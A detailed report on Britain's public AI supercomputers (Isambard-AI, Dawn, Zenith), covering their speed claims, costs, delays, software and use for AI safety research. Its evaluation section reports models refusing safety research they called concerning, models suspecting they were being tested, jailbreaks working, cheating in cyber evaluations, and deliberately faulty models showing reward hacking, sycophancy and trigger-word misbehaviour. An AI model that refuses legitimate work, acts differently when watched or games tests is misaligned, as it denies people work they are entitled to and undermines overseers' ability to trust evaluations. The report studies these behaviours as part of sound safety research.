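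Isambard-AI has therefore fulfilled DSIT's tenfold promise on the 64-bit measure, because its 216.5 petaFLOPS is almost eleven times the speed of ARCHER2. Nvidia repeated the claim at the launch in a blog post also titled *Isambard-AI*, and added that the machine had more computing power than all other British supercomputers combined.

DSIT and UKRI described the baseline for the thirtyfold claim differently, but the Bristol team agrees with UKRI that Isambard-AI has about 30 times the AI performance that the whole country had before. Dividing its 21 exaFLOPS by 30 gives an earlier national total of 0.7 exaFLOPS, or about 0.7 petaFLOPS for each of the 984 A100s that the review counted. An A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and its highest advertised speed at 16 bits is about 0.6 petaFLOPS, so the claim almost certainly compares 8-bit speed on the new chips with 16-bit speed on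 the old ones. If both run at 16 bits, an H100 is a little over three times as fast as an A100, and there are five and a half times as many of them, which makes the increase about eighteenfold. This is still a huge change for British researchers, but those whose work needs 16-bit precision got much less than a thirtyfold increase.

### Yearly capacity and cost

Isambard-AI's maximum of 47.7 million GPU-hours a year assumes that every GPU works for all 8,760 hours. No shared computer achieves this, because parts fail, staff need time for maintenance, and a big job may have to wait for enough nodes to become free. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a little spare to keep queues short. Ninety per cent of the maximum is 43 million GPU-hours, but the total is slightly lower if that percentage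 applies only to nodes open to users. On the first part of the machine, two of the 42 nodes handled logins instead of research, and losing the same share across the whole system would leave about 41 million.

The quantum chemistry project that would have needed every public A100 in Britain for 36 days would take under a week on the whole of Isambard-AI, even if its chips were no faster than A100s. Training BLOOM would use less than 3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

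The 90% figure measures how much of the machine is allocated, not how efficiently people use it, because a badly written program can hold a hundred GPUs for a day and leave them idle for most of it.

The Bristol team puts the cost of the hardware, including the data centre and its cooling and power equipment, at over £200 million. Running costs, mostly electricity and then staff, bring the total to over £300 million across five or six years. Alam (2025) repeated both figures a year later in a talk, *Status of UK AI Supercomputing*. If the machine delivers about 42 million GPU-hours a year for five years, each GPU-hour costs the public around £1.40. Running the machine at its full power of 5 MW for a year would use about 44 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost £11 million at 25 pence per kilowatt-hour. The centre also employs about 35 people.

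These totals are hard to reconcile with the £225 million that ministers announced, because under the grant terms that money covers operating costs as well as construction. The government may have agreed to pay more over the machine's life. That might explain the £350 million it expects to have spent in Bristol and Cambridge by 2030, which would leave up to £50 million for Dawn, but no published account confirms this.

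### A year behind schedule

Ministers had publicly promised a working AIRR from summer 2024. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* divided the work into a small test system and, six months later, the main machine.

| Stage | Date in the grant terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First 168 GPUs running | 31 March 2024 | Powered up on 26 March 2024 |
| Main machine running | 30 September 2024 | Power-up began in June 2025, official launch in July |
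| Research on the main machine | December 2024 | August 2025 |

The small system met its date, although its first outside users did not arrive until about June. The main machine missed its date by months. Ministers had expected it to be working in summer 2024, but the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025) reports that construction at the car park only began on 3 June that year. Alam and colleagues date the arrival of the second data centre to November 2024 and of the computer itself to March 2025.

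Alam and colleagues give several reasons for the difficulties. The site needed more than 4 MW of extra power, and the work that depended on local authorities did not keep pace. Some permissions took longer than expected. Insurers' requirements forced the team to redesign parts of the physical and digital security, because HPE's modules usually stand inside a secure site and these were in a car park. Requirements also changed during the project. Alam and colleagues do not say how many months each problem cost. They say the extra money and staff protected the schedule, but they do not compare their dates with the ones in the grant.

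At the launch, the university's vice-chancellor, Evelyn Welch, praised the delivery of the facility "in just under 24 months" (University of Bristol, *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*). Supercomputers of this size usually take three to five years. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that London Economics, the consultants who evaluated the AIRR for the government, called the speed of its set-up "remarkable" compared with ordinary public projects. Bristol built the machine unusually fast, but finished about a year later than ministers had said it would. The promised date was probably unrealistic from the start. The Future of Compute panel had quoted an estimate of 18 months, so a contract signed in October 2023 would have produced a working machine in April 2025.

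The delay lost researchers up to 31 million GPU-hours, which the main machine's 5,280 GPUs could have supplied between December 2024 and August 2025. The initial grant still ends in December 2029, so researchers will get less than four and a half of the planned five years unless the government uses its option of an extra year.

In the meantime they had the first 168 GPUs, of which 160 were open to users. When this system came online in 2024, the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, named the AI Safety Institute among the organisations that would benefit (HPCwire, *UK’s Isambard-AI Supercomputer Goes Online, Ranking 2nd Greenest Globally*). UKRI issued a wider invitation in January 2025, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*. It warned applicants that the systems were still being tested and told them not to expect the support a national service normally gives. UKRI wanted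 projects that served the government's five missions, such as economic growth and the health service, and mentioned AI safety as one example of suitable basic research.

By June 2025 almost 60 projects had used about 100,000 GPU-hours since the start of the year. The projects covered medical imaging, computational chemistry, safety research and the fine-tuning of language models. A group at University College London used the system to build multilingual models. The average project got about 1,700 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one GPU for ten weeks. The total is only about a sixth of what 160 GPUs could have supplied since January. The count may leave out testing and some government work, or the early users may have needed time to learn an unfamiliar machine.

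For safety research, the priority access announced at Bletchley Park therefore meant access to at most 160 GPUs in Bristol until the summer of 2025. That was enough to test and fine-tune open models, but too few for routine experiments with large-scale training. Training a model like BLOOM would have taken all 160 GPUs about three months, even if each did the work of three A100s.

### World ranking and a possible successor

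When ministers announced the machine in November 2023, its expected speed would have made it the fifth fastest in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *21 ExaFLOP Isambard-AI Supercomputer Uses 5,448 GH200 Grace Hopper Superchips*. It entered the Top500 in June 2025 at 11th in the world and sixth in Europe, and was still 11th that November. It fell to 13th in June 2026, in the list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), and Salmon puts it 15th in November 2026. Its score has not changed, but other countries and companies have built faster machines. Germany's JUPITER, which uses the same kind of superchip, reached 1,000 petaFLOPS, more than four times Isambard-AI's score.

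The ranking overstates Isambard-AI's standing as an AI computer, because it counts only machines whose owners submit a result, and many companies with large AI clusters do not submit one. Olson notes that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in a single data centre in Tennessee, which is 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

The Bristol team would like to build a larger machine in the field opposite but does not yet have the money. Olson reports that the team has secured access to ten times as much electrical power there. That would be about 50 MW, enough for some 54,000 GPUs at Isambard-AI's power use per chip, though newer chips tend to draw more power and do more work. For now, the team is adding a large data store, the Bristol AI Data Facility, and preparing a service that will run trained AI models for many users at once. The £750 million national AI supercomputer that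 ministers announced in June 2026 is a separate project.

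## Dawn and its successor Zenith

Cambridge had a large machine running long before Bristol did. Dawn has 1,024 GPUs, about six times as many as the small system Bristol ran until the summer of 2025, so until then Dawn held most of the AIRR's hardware. However, researchers could use only part of Dawn during that time. Dawn also uses Intel GPUs, while most AI researchers write their software for Nvidia's.

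### Hardware and speed

Dell supplied Dawn's 256 servers. Each contains two 48-core Intel processors and four Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550s, according to the University of Cambridge's user documentation, *Dawn*. Each GPU has 128 gibibytes of memory, so a server has 512 gibibytes of GPU memory, more than an Isambard-AI node. One server can therefore run BLOOM with memory left over. The network provides a 200-gigabit connection for every GPU, as Isambard-AI's does.

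StackHPC, the small British firm in the partnership, worked on the cloud software, Scientific OpenStack. Researchers use it to reach Dawn and Cambridge's other computers through a single control panel, and staff can use it to set up separate research platforms without rearranging any hardware.

Dawn's measured 64-bit speed is 19.46 petaFLOPS, according to TOP500's *Dawn*. That is about the same as ARCHER2 and one eleventh of Isambard-AI. Dawn reached only 36% of its theoretical maximum, while Isambard-AI reached 78%. The early test date may explain part of the shortfall. Kornet, a Cambridge engineer, notes in the slides *Dawn*, from about December 2023, that the servers had half their network links when the team ran its October benchmarks. Salmon reports that Dawn entered the world ranking at about 40th in November 2023 and had fallen to 117th by November 2026.

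The university called Dawn Britain's fastest AI supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn* calls this claim "dubious", because Dawn matched ARCHER2's speed at 64-bit precision and Intel had not published Dawn's speed at the lower precisions that matter for AI.

### Installed in 2023, fully open in 2025

Dawn was already running on 1 November 2023, when ministers promised that it would be running within two months. Some of the benchmarks took place in October, and Kornet's slides say the TOP500 tests came three weeks after the servers were delivered. In the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge, Intel and Dell join forces on UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, Paul Calleja, the director of Cambridge's research computing service, called the machine "deployed and ready to use now". The summit may have helped bring this existing machine into the AIRR.

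Opening Dawn to users took longer. In December 2023, 16 of the 256 servers were open for early access, and seven invited research groups were due to start. Kornet expected the other 240 servers to follow by the end of January 2024. The university says early access began that January, and Data Center Dynamics reports an official launch in February.

But in July 2024 Dawn was still "not yet publicly operational", the AI minister Kanishka Narayan later told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said early users then had a limited service with around 400 of the GPUs. In January 2025 UKRI was still looking for pilot projects to test both AIRR systems during commissioning. Dawn became a full national service, with all 1,024 GPUs, when the AIRR opened in July 2025.

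Ministers kept their promise if "running" means the computer was on and a few invited groups could log in. Researchers who took the announcement to mean they could apply for the whole machine had to wait more than twenty months.

Narayan did not explain what was happening with the other 600 or so GPUs in July 2024. Engineers may still have been working on them, or Cambridge and its partners may have been using them outside the AIRR. Intel and Dell had a stake in the machine. Data Center Dynamics reports that they offered to pay for the whole first phase, and Intel (2023) described UKRI's money as "additional investment". The acknowledgement that Cambridge provides for Dawn's users to put in their papers names DSIT as well as the two companies, so some public money did go in. If the suppliers paid for much of the hardware, the £75 million that ITPro gave as Dawn's cost is even less likely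 to be the price of the first thousand GPUs.

Dawn's second phase, which the government was to fund, was planned for 2024 but did not arrive. Calleja had hoped it would have ten times the performance. According to Narayan's answer, Dawn had the same 1,024 Intel chips in April 2026 as in July 2025.

### Running AI code without Nvidia

Most AI researchers use PyTorch, a free library of building blocks for neural networks, instead of writing GPU instructions directly. When a researcher's program multiplies two grids of numbers, PyTorch passes the job to lower-level code for the particular chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, that code uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Intel's equivalent is oneAPI, which is meant to work on other companies' chips as well.

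For someone who works only in PyTorch, moving to Dawn is easy in principle. According to PyTorch's *Intel GPU Support*, users need to change the device name in their code from "cuda" to "xpu" and make few other changes. However, the official version of PyTorch didn't support Dawn's GPUs until version 2.5 in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. Earlier users had to rely on Intel's own AI software.

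Even in version 2.5, two important features were still in development. One was distributed training, which spreads a model's training over many GPUs and is much of the reason for using a supercomputer. The other was quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Later PyTorch documentation still labels its Intel GPU support a "prototype". Researchers could get work done on Dawn, but they had to expect more faults and missing features than on an Nvidia machine.

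Code written directly in CUDA needs much more work. Researchers write such code when PyTorch's standard operations are too slow or do not include what they need. Kornet recommended translating it into SYCL, an open standard based on C++ that works on GPUs from all the main makers. A free tool, SYCLomatic, is supposed to do 80% to 90% of the conversion. A programmer has to do the rest by hand, then check that the new version gives the same answers and is not much slower.

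This probably discouraged safety researchers in particular. Researchers who study how an open model reaches its answers often start from another group's published code. Most such code is written for Nvidia GPUs, so it might have run the same day on Bristol's 160.

Physicists were in a better position. Many simulation programs are written in Fortran or C++, and programmers can use OpenMP, an older standard, to mark the parts that should run on a GPU. Intel's chips were an advantage for some physicists. Aurora, a two-exaFLOPS machine at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has a similar Intel design. Rob Akers of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) called it Dawn's "big sister", and UKAEA wanted to work with the American laboratories that use it.

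### The case for a second supplier

Calleja thought the inconvenience was worth it. In his interview with Data Center Dynamics he argued that a country has to consider price, delivery times and security, and that depending on one supplier is bad for all three. He proposed spending two thirds of the national hardware budget on the market leader and one third on "growing the supply chain". He also objected to Nvidia's software, which in his view is designed to lock customers in. Large scientific programs may be used for 30 years, while a generation of hardware lasts about four, so a program that works only on one company's chips commits its users to that company for the long term.

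The AIRR never reached Calleja's ratio. Intel made about 16% of the GPUs in its first two machines.

Buying from a weaker supplier carries the risk that it will give up. In January 2025 Intel cancelled the release of its next major AI chip, Falcon Shores, and kept it for internal testing, according to Fortune's *Intel’s AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025). Its interim co-chief executive, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, admitted that Intel was not yet taking part "in a meaningful way" in the cloud market for AI chips. The cancellation made it much less certain that Cambridge researchers who had spent months adapting their code to Intel's GPUs could move to a faster machine. Those who had used SYCL or oneAPI could at least hope to run their code on other hardware, which was part of Calleja's argument for open standards.

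A second supplier also gives Britain only limited independence. It helps if Nvidia raises its prices or has no chips to sell, but it would help little if the US government restricted exports, because Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American.

### Fusion, medicine and climate

Dawn's owners and users kept to the uses the UK government had listed in November 2023: fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling. UKAEA and Cambridge used it for a detailed simulation, or "digital twin", of the prototype fusion power plant that Britain hopes will be producing electricity by 2040. The University of Cambridge's *The rise of Dawn* begins with the AI Safety Summit and then describes work in clean energy, personalised medicine and climate. By January 2026 Dawn had supported over 350 projects, including a cancer vaccine project to identify which parts of a tumour the immune system should attack.

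In Cambridge's announcement, only Donelan, the minister, spoke about AI safety. Calleja and the representatives of Intel, Dell and UKAEA talked about simulation, growth and the variety of hardware. The university repeated the government's earlier phrase about the safe use of AI, but applied it to the AIRR as a whole.

There is no known AI safety project on Dawn, and a search of preprints found no safety papers that credit the machine. This is weak evidence, because researchers sometimes forget acknowledgements and the government's own safety team does not publish all its work. Still, the AI Safety Institute had been promised priority access, and in mid-2024 Dawn's early users had more than twice as many GPUs as Bristol's. If the institute ran large experiments on Dawn, it has not drawn attention to them.

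The way projects are assigned may partly explain the absence of safety work on Dawn. UKRI sends each successful applicant to Cambridge or Bristol according to suitability and availability. A safety project with Nvidia code would naturally go to Bristol, and one that combines AI with physical simulation would suit Cambridge. If so, the absence of safety work on Dawn is weak evidence of how much the AIRR supports overall. It does mean that the safety promise depended almost entirely on Isambard-AI, whose main system opened a year late.

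### The 2026 upgrade

On 26 January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity in Cambridge sixfold by the spring. The new GPUs were AMD's MI355X, again in Dell servers with StackHPC's software. In the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, Narayan's main reasons were that British researchers and start-ups lacked the computing power to compete with the biggest companies, and that a wider range of technology would make national computing more resilient. The second reason is close to what Calleja had argued two years earlier. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned AI safety.

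Cambridge officially launched Dawn's successor, Zenith, in June. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* dates early access from August, but at least one group was using the machine before then. At the launch, Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute described how retraining on Zenith had improved IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice.

The sixfold claim is hard to check because the government did not publish the number of GPUs or the precision at which it compared them. Each MI355X has 2.25 times the memory of one of Dawn's GPUs and can read from it about 2.5 times as fast. If Dawn stayed in service and the government meant memory speed, Zenith would need around 2,000 GPUs to bring the total to six times Dawn's. That would leave less than £18,000 of the £36 million for each GPU and its share of a server, which looks too low next to McIntosh-Smith's figure of £25,000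 for each of Bristol's older chips. The claim more likely refers to low-precision arithmetic, where newer chips have improved most. Zenith is also funded by a second public programme, the National Compute Resource, so the £36 million may not be its full cost.

AMD's chips remove much of the software problem. PyTorch treats an AMD GPU as a "cuda" device, so code for Nvidia's GPUs "generally runs unchanged", according to the guide. But when the guide was written, torchrun, PyTorch's usual tool for starting training jobs, worked only within a single server of eight GPUs because communication between servers failed. Larger jobs had to use other launchers.

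### Does Zenith replace Dawn?

Zenith is a separate machine, and Dawn still exists alongside it. The University of Cambridge's service page, *Dawn*, lists "Zenith and Dawn" together as the university's AIRR systems. Zenith has its own login servers, and the guide mentions Dawn as still in use. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* calls Zenith "the upgraded version" of Dawn, which could mislead readers into thinking that engineers swapped Dawn's chips.

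For new applicants, though, Zenith seems to have taken Dawn's place. The UK government's *AI Research Resource*, the programme's main public page, now offers access through Isambard-AI and Zenith and does not mention Dawn. A record of the page's changes (UK government, *AI Research Resource*, 2025) shows that it still named Dawn on 25 August 2026. UKRI lets applicants to its entry-level scheme ask for time on "Isambard-AI or Zenith". Officials have not announced Dawn's retirement, and Intel remains on the list of partners. If Dawn has closed to new national projects, it was fully open to them for little more than a year.

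Cambridge presents Zenith as a tool for science and national self-reliance. The University of Cambridge's *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer* calls it Britain's largest "AI-for-science platform", for research in health, energy and the environment. Cambridge also developed a machine for fusion researchers, Sunrise, with UKAEA. Alongside the Zenith launch, Cambridge, AMD and Dell announced a Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, where organisations will test and deploy AI on AMD's hardware. Baldock (2026), in *AMD, Dell and University of Cambridge set SAIL on AI lab*, reprints the companies' press release, which promises "secure, trusted and scalable" deployments. That promise is aimed at hospitals and public bodies that want dependable software, and has little to do with the bioweapons and cyberattacks that ministers had in mind at Bletchley Park.

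## Model evaluation and the computing it needs

In November 2023, DSIT promised that public supercomputers would help researchers analyse the safety of advanced AI models. Researchers do this in at least four ways, which differ widely in the computing and access they require. They can send prompts to a company's model over the internet, which takes little computing but depends on what the company lets them see. They can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers set during training), and study the calculations inside it. They can fine-tune such a model to test whether its safeguards survive. They can also pretrain their own model from scratch, which requires a great many GPUs but no company's permission.

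### Testing a company's model through its interface

Most of what governments call model evaluation happens through an API, while the model runs in a data centre that its developer owns or rents. To test hacking skills, the tester may also run a small simulated network for the model to attack. The tester doesn't need a supercomputer for any of this, because running the model takes the most computing and the developer handles that.

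On 5 February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that AISI had begun testing leading companies' models before release, as nine companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. Staff were checking whether the models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, could harm individuals and society, or could act autonomously (for example, by copying themselves or deceiving people), and whether their safeguards were weak. The AIRR's first 168 GPUs in Bristol were switched on seven weeks later. A few of Dawn's servers were already open to invited groups, but testers don't need them to query a closed model.

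In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth presented test results for publicly available models. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, had worked. AISI also released its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Hogarth did not say in either report which computers AISI used, and he mentioned the government's £1.5 billion for AI computing only as part of its wider AI policy.

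*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a later evaluation, which tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. It covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, along with OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model received instructions that placed it inside such a company, and a task such as producing training data to make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself. In some versions, the model to be changed was the tested model itself. Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and made up the results of the tested model's tool calls. If the tested model refused or became suspicious, Sonnet could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

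The team found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some conversations, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the new Opus often openly refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning.

The study's weak point is how much the companies let AISI see. A model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so the team counted how often each model raised that possibility. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Opus in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did. But Anthropic had given AISI its models' full chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI had not. GPT-5 also writes little other text while it is using tools. AISI therefore could not tell whether GPT-5 never suspected a test or did so only in reasoning that AISI couldn't see,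 and more GPUs would not have settled the question.

The team had other difficulties of this kind. To make the scenarios realistic, they rebuilt the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by intercepting the requests it sends to Anthropic. Their comparison sample of genuine use came from AISI's own staff. In one comparison, they used the released version of Opus 4.5 instead of the pre-release one because of "availability issues".

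Souly and colleagues do not credit a supercomputer or describe the computing they used. The four tested models and the Sonnet model that ran the conversations are all closed, so the heavy computation must have run on servers that Anthropic and OpenAI own or rent.

Interface testing may become more expensive. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has argued that evaluations of AI agents need to account for test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a task. An agent that fails with little compute may succeed if it can think for longer or make more attempts, so a test that allows too little could miss a dangerous ability. For a closed model, the evaluator pays the developer for this compute, usually by the token (a word or piece of a word), and free GPU-hours in Bristol don't reduce that cost. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability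 evaluations. An evaluator therefore has to examine how a model got its score, which again depends on how much of the model's working the developer reveals.

### Looking inside open-weight models

A researcher who has a model's parameters can record the intermediate numbers the model calculates, change some of them, and see how this affects its answer. The Taskforce wanted Isambard-AI partly for this kind of work.

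The main requirement is memory. A parameter stored at 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes and fits on two of Isambard-AI's GPUs. A model with 550 billion parameters takes 1,100 gigabytes, which just fits on three of Isambard-AI's four-GPU nodes. Many universities could afford the hardware for the smaller model but not for the larger one.

Recording the intermediate numbers takes a lot of storage too. Suppose a fairly small model has 32 layers and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about 262 kilobytes per token. Saving all of them for a billion tokens would take about 262 terabytes, over 1% of Isambard-AI's main store. In practice researchers save only a selection, but a large interpretability project can still outgrow an ordinary university cluster.

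The better open models are, the more researchers can learn about frontier models from this work. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So British researchers can now study the inner workings of models that, at least on cyber tasks, would have been close to the frontier half a year ago, and no company can stop them. This access is the best reason to think that the 2023 promise was more than rhetoric. Still, a discovery about how DeepSeek's model works may not hold for GPT-5, whose developer trained it differently and has not published its parameters.

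### Fine-tuning, where AISI has used Isambard

Safety researchers fine-tune models partly to see whether they can remove the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a safeguard that disappears after an hour of training offers little protection. Researchers also create "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate fault, to test remedies on.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, did the second of these at AISI. Consistency training trains a model to give consistent answers, for instance by having it answer a question several ways and training it on the answer it was most confident in. Developers like the method because it needs hardly any human labelling. To test what happens when a model is consistently wrong, Africa and Mani made 108 faulty models from seven open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and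 applied seven kinds of consistency training in more than 600 runs.

The effect depended on the fault. Reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, decreased in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, decreased in 72%. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, decreased in only 25% and usually got worse. One of the seven methods makes the model's internal numbers match for two versions of a question. It reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and increased sycophancy by 19. This method can't be run through an ordinary text interface because it needs access to those internal numbers.

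Africa and Mani write that access to "Isambard", from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, made their compute-intensive research possible. They do not say which Isambard machine they used, but it was almost certainly Isambard-AI, because Isambard 3 is a conventional supercomputer. This is good evidence that the AIRR helped AISI do its own research.

It is also evidence of a computing shortage. Africa and Mani repeated each experiment on the smaller models five times with different random starting points, but had enough computing for only one run of each on the 70-billion-parameter models. In those single runs the pattern seemed to change, with emergent misalignment vanishing and reward hacking increasing. It is hard to tell from one run whether this was due to model size or chance, and the large models are the most similar to those companies deploy. The paper doesn't date the experiments,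 so they may have been run when Bristol had only 160 GPUs for users.

AISI has passed some of its access on to others. Geodesic Research, a charitably funded group, worked with one co-author from AISI and one from OpenAI on a way to confine a model's bad behaviour to a special setting. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), they invented a word and trained a model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when that word is in their instructions. They then trained the model on harmful financial, medical and sporting advice with the word in its instructions, and tested it without the word. The 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same instructions but not the documents. On tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

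However, risky advice rose back to 51% when the model was told that it was in "quarantine mode", even without the invented word. Instructing the model to give harmful advice during training, so that it does not learn to do so without the instruction, was much simpler and worked as well or better. The original method was also ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

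O'Brien and colleagues thank AISI for access to Isambard-AI, without which they could not have done the work. Memory is probably a large part of the reason. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages at higher precision. At that rate, the 120-billion-parameter model would need at least 20 of Isambard-AI's GPUs and the largest model at least 92, not counting memory for the text. Africa and Mani avoided most of this memory use by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of added ones.

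Both teams still depended on AI companies. Africa and Mani used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade their models' answers. The Geodesic team used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to help generate its training documents and mark its tests.

### Pretraining and the arithmetic of scale

Researchers can answer some questions only by training a new model. To find out what happens when a model has never read about dangerous biology, they have to choose the text and train from scratch, since they cannot learn this by adjusting a model that has. Nobody can refuse them access to a model they make themselves, so the obstacle is almost entirely compute, along with the skill to use it.

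A simple rule gives the amount:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOPs. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error takes about 4 more FLOPs per parameter. These figures leave out some smaller calculations. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those are counted.

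*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for testing the rule. The team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, removed text related to biological threats from the training data and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. By the rule, one pretraining run takes 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. At the measured average of 558 trillion FLOPs a second on each H100 GPU, that would take 11,300 GPU-hours. The paper reports 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs.

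The team's settings show that the GPUs saved memory by discarding many intermediate results and recalculating them later, a common technique that probably explains the gap. This adds about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Raising the total from 6 to 8 increases the estimate to 15,100 GPU-hours, close to the reported figure. Excluding the repeated operations, each GPU performed about 405 trillion a second.

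Four hundred trillion useful operations a second per GPU is therefore a fair assumption for Isambard-AI, whose superchips contain the same type of GPU. At that rate, its 5,448 GPUs would together perform about 2.2 × 10^18 useful operations a second. A very large training run of 10^26 FLOPs, enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, would take 46 million seconds, or about 530 days, even with no other users and no breakdowns. That is nearly a third of the five years of operation that the government originally funded.

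The AIRR can easily support smaller experiments. In UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a competition for time on Isambard-AI, each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. The smallest award would be enough for three pretraining runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the largest for almost 90.

| Job | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 | 9 | 6 seconds |
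| Train a 120-billion-parameter model further on 600 million tokens | up to 4.3 × 10^20 | up to 300 | up to 3 minutes |
| Pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10^22 | 16,000 | 3 hours |
| Use the largest award in the UKRI competition | 2 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | 11 days |
| Pretrain a model with 10^26 FLOPs | 10^26 | 69 million | 530 days |

All these figures assume that each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Nobody could spread a small job over the whole machine, and real projects use far more computing than a single run because researchers make and test many versions of a model. But the table shows why fine-tuning research needs a modest share of a supercomputer, while a frontier-sized run needs more computing power than the UK has.

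Leading companies do have that much computing. The 220,000 Nvidia chips that Anthropic can use in Tennessee, by Olson's count, could complete the same 10^26 FLOPs in about 13 days at the same speed per chip, or sooner if the chips are newer, and this is only one data centre. Isambard-AI is closer to what a leading company had in 2022, when Meta used 21,400 A100s for its AI research. Isambard-AI's GPUs are equal to roughly 17,000 A100s at 16-bit precision.

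The public machine can support pretraining experiments on small models, but it cannot reproduce a frontier model to find out how its training made it dangerous or safe. Researchers do not yet know whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, and the fine-tuning results are not very encouraging. The Geodesic team's method worked at one model size but failed at a smaller one, and Africa and Mani's findings may have reversed at 70 billion parameters.

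### The computing AISI gets elsewhere

The *Deep Ignorance* team did its pretraining, which needed the most computing, on commercial machines. O'Brien and colleagues put the computing contract for all the pretraining runs at $476,000, and developed their filters on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. They used "the Isambard compute cluster" for the later fine-tuning attacks. For this they thank GW4, an alliance of four universities including Bristol, and the Met Office, the national weather service. Those were the partners behind an earlier Isambard, so the acknowledgement does not establish that the AIRR was involved. The team published its results in August 2025, the month research began on Isambard-AI's main system, so it could not have waited for that machine.

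AISI has also relied on companies to provide computing to researchers outside government. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the project. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Anthropic was also providing compute. AISI still advertises cloud and API credits to applicants.

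The estimated public cost of Isambard-AI is £1.40 a GPU-hour. At that rate, £5 million would buy about 3.6 million GPU-hours, or 8% to 9% of what the machine supplies in a year. It would probably buy fewer at a cloud company's prices. The government could have set aside that much time on its own new supercomputer, but the cloud is more practical for a fund that supports researchers abroad. UKRI's competition was open only to people based in Britain, whereas cloud credits work anywhere. API credits also pay for access to closed models, which AIRR time cannot do.

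### Does safety research need a public supercomputer?

Defenders of public computing can argue that it makes testing more independent. Anthropic submits its models to AISI for testing and also supplies computing to AISI's grant programme. There is no sign that this has softened any result, but a regulator that relied on a drug company for its laboratory would rightly attract suspicion. Testers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to them or the company. In June 2026, Olson reports, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. Testers could still have run an open-weight model on a computer in Bristol during that time.

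This argument is good for research on open models but weak for research on closed ones. However many GPUs the AI Security Institute owned, it would still need Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased Claude model. Its relationship with Google DeepMind, which it recently extended with a new research agreement, also depends on the company's consent. If the concern is only about who pays, the government could replace Anthropic's credits with cash much faster than it could build a data centre.

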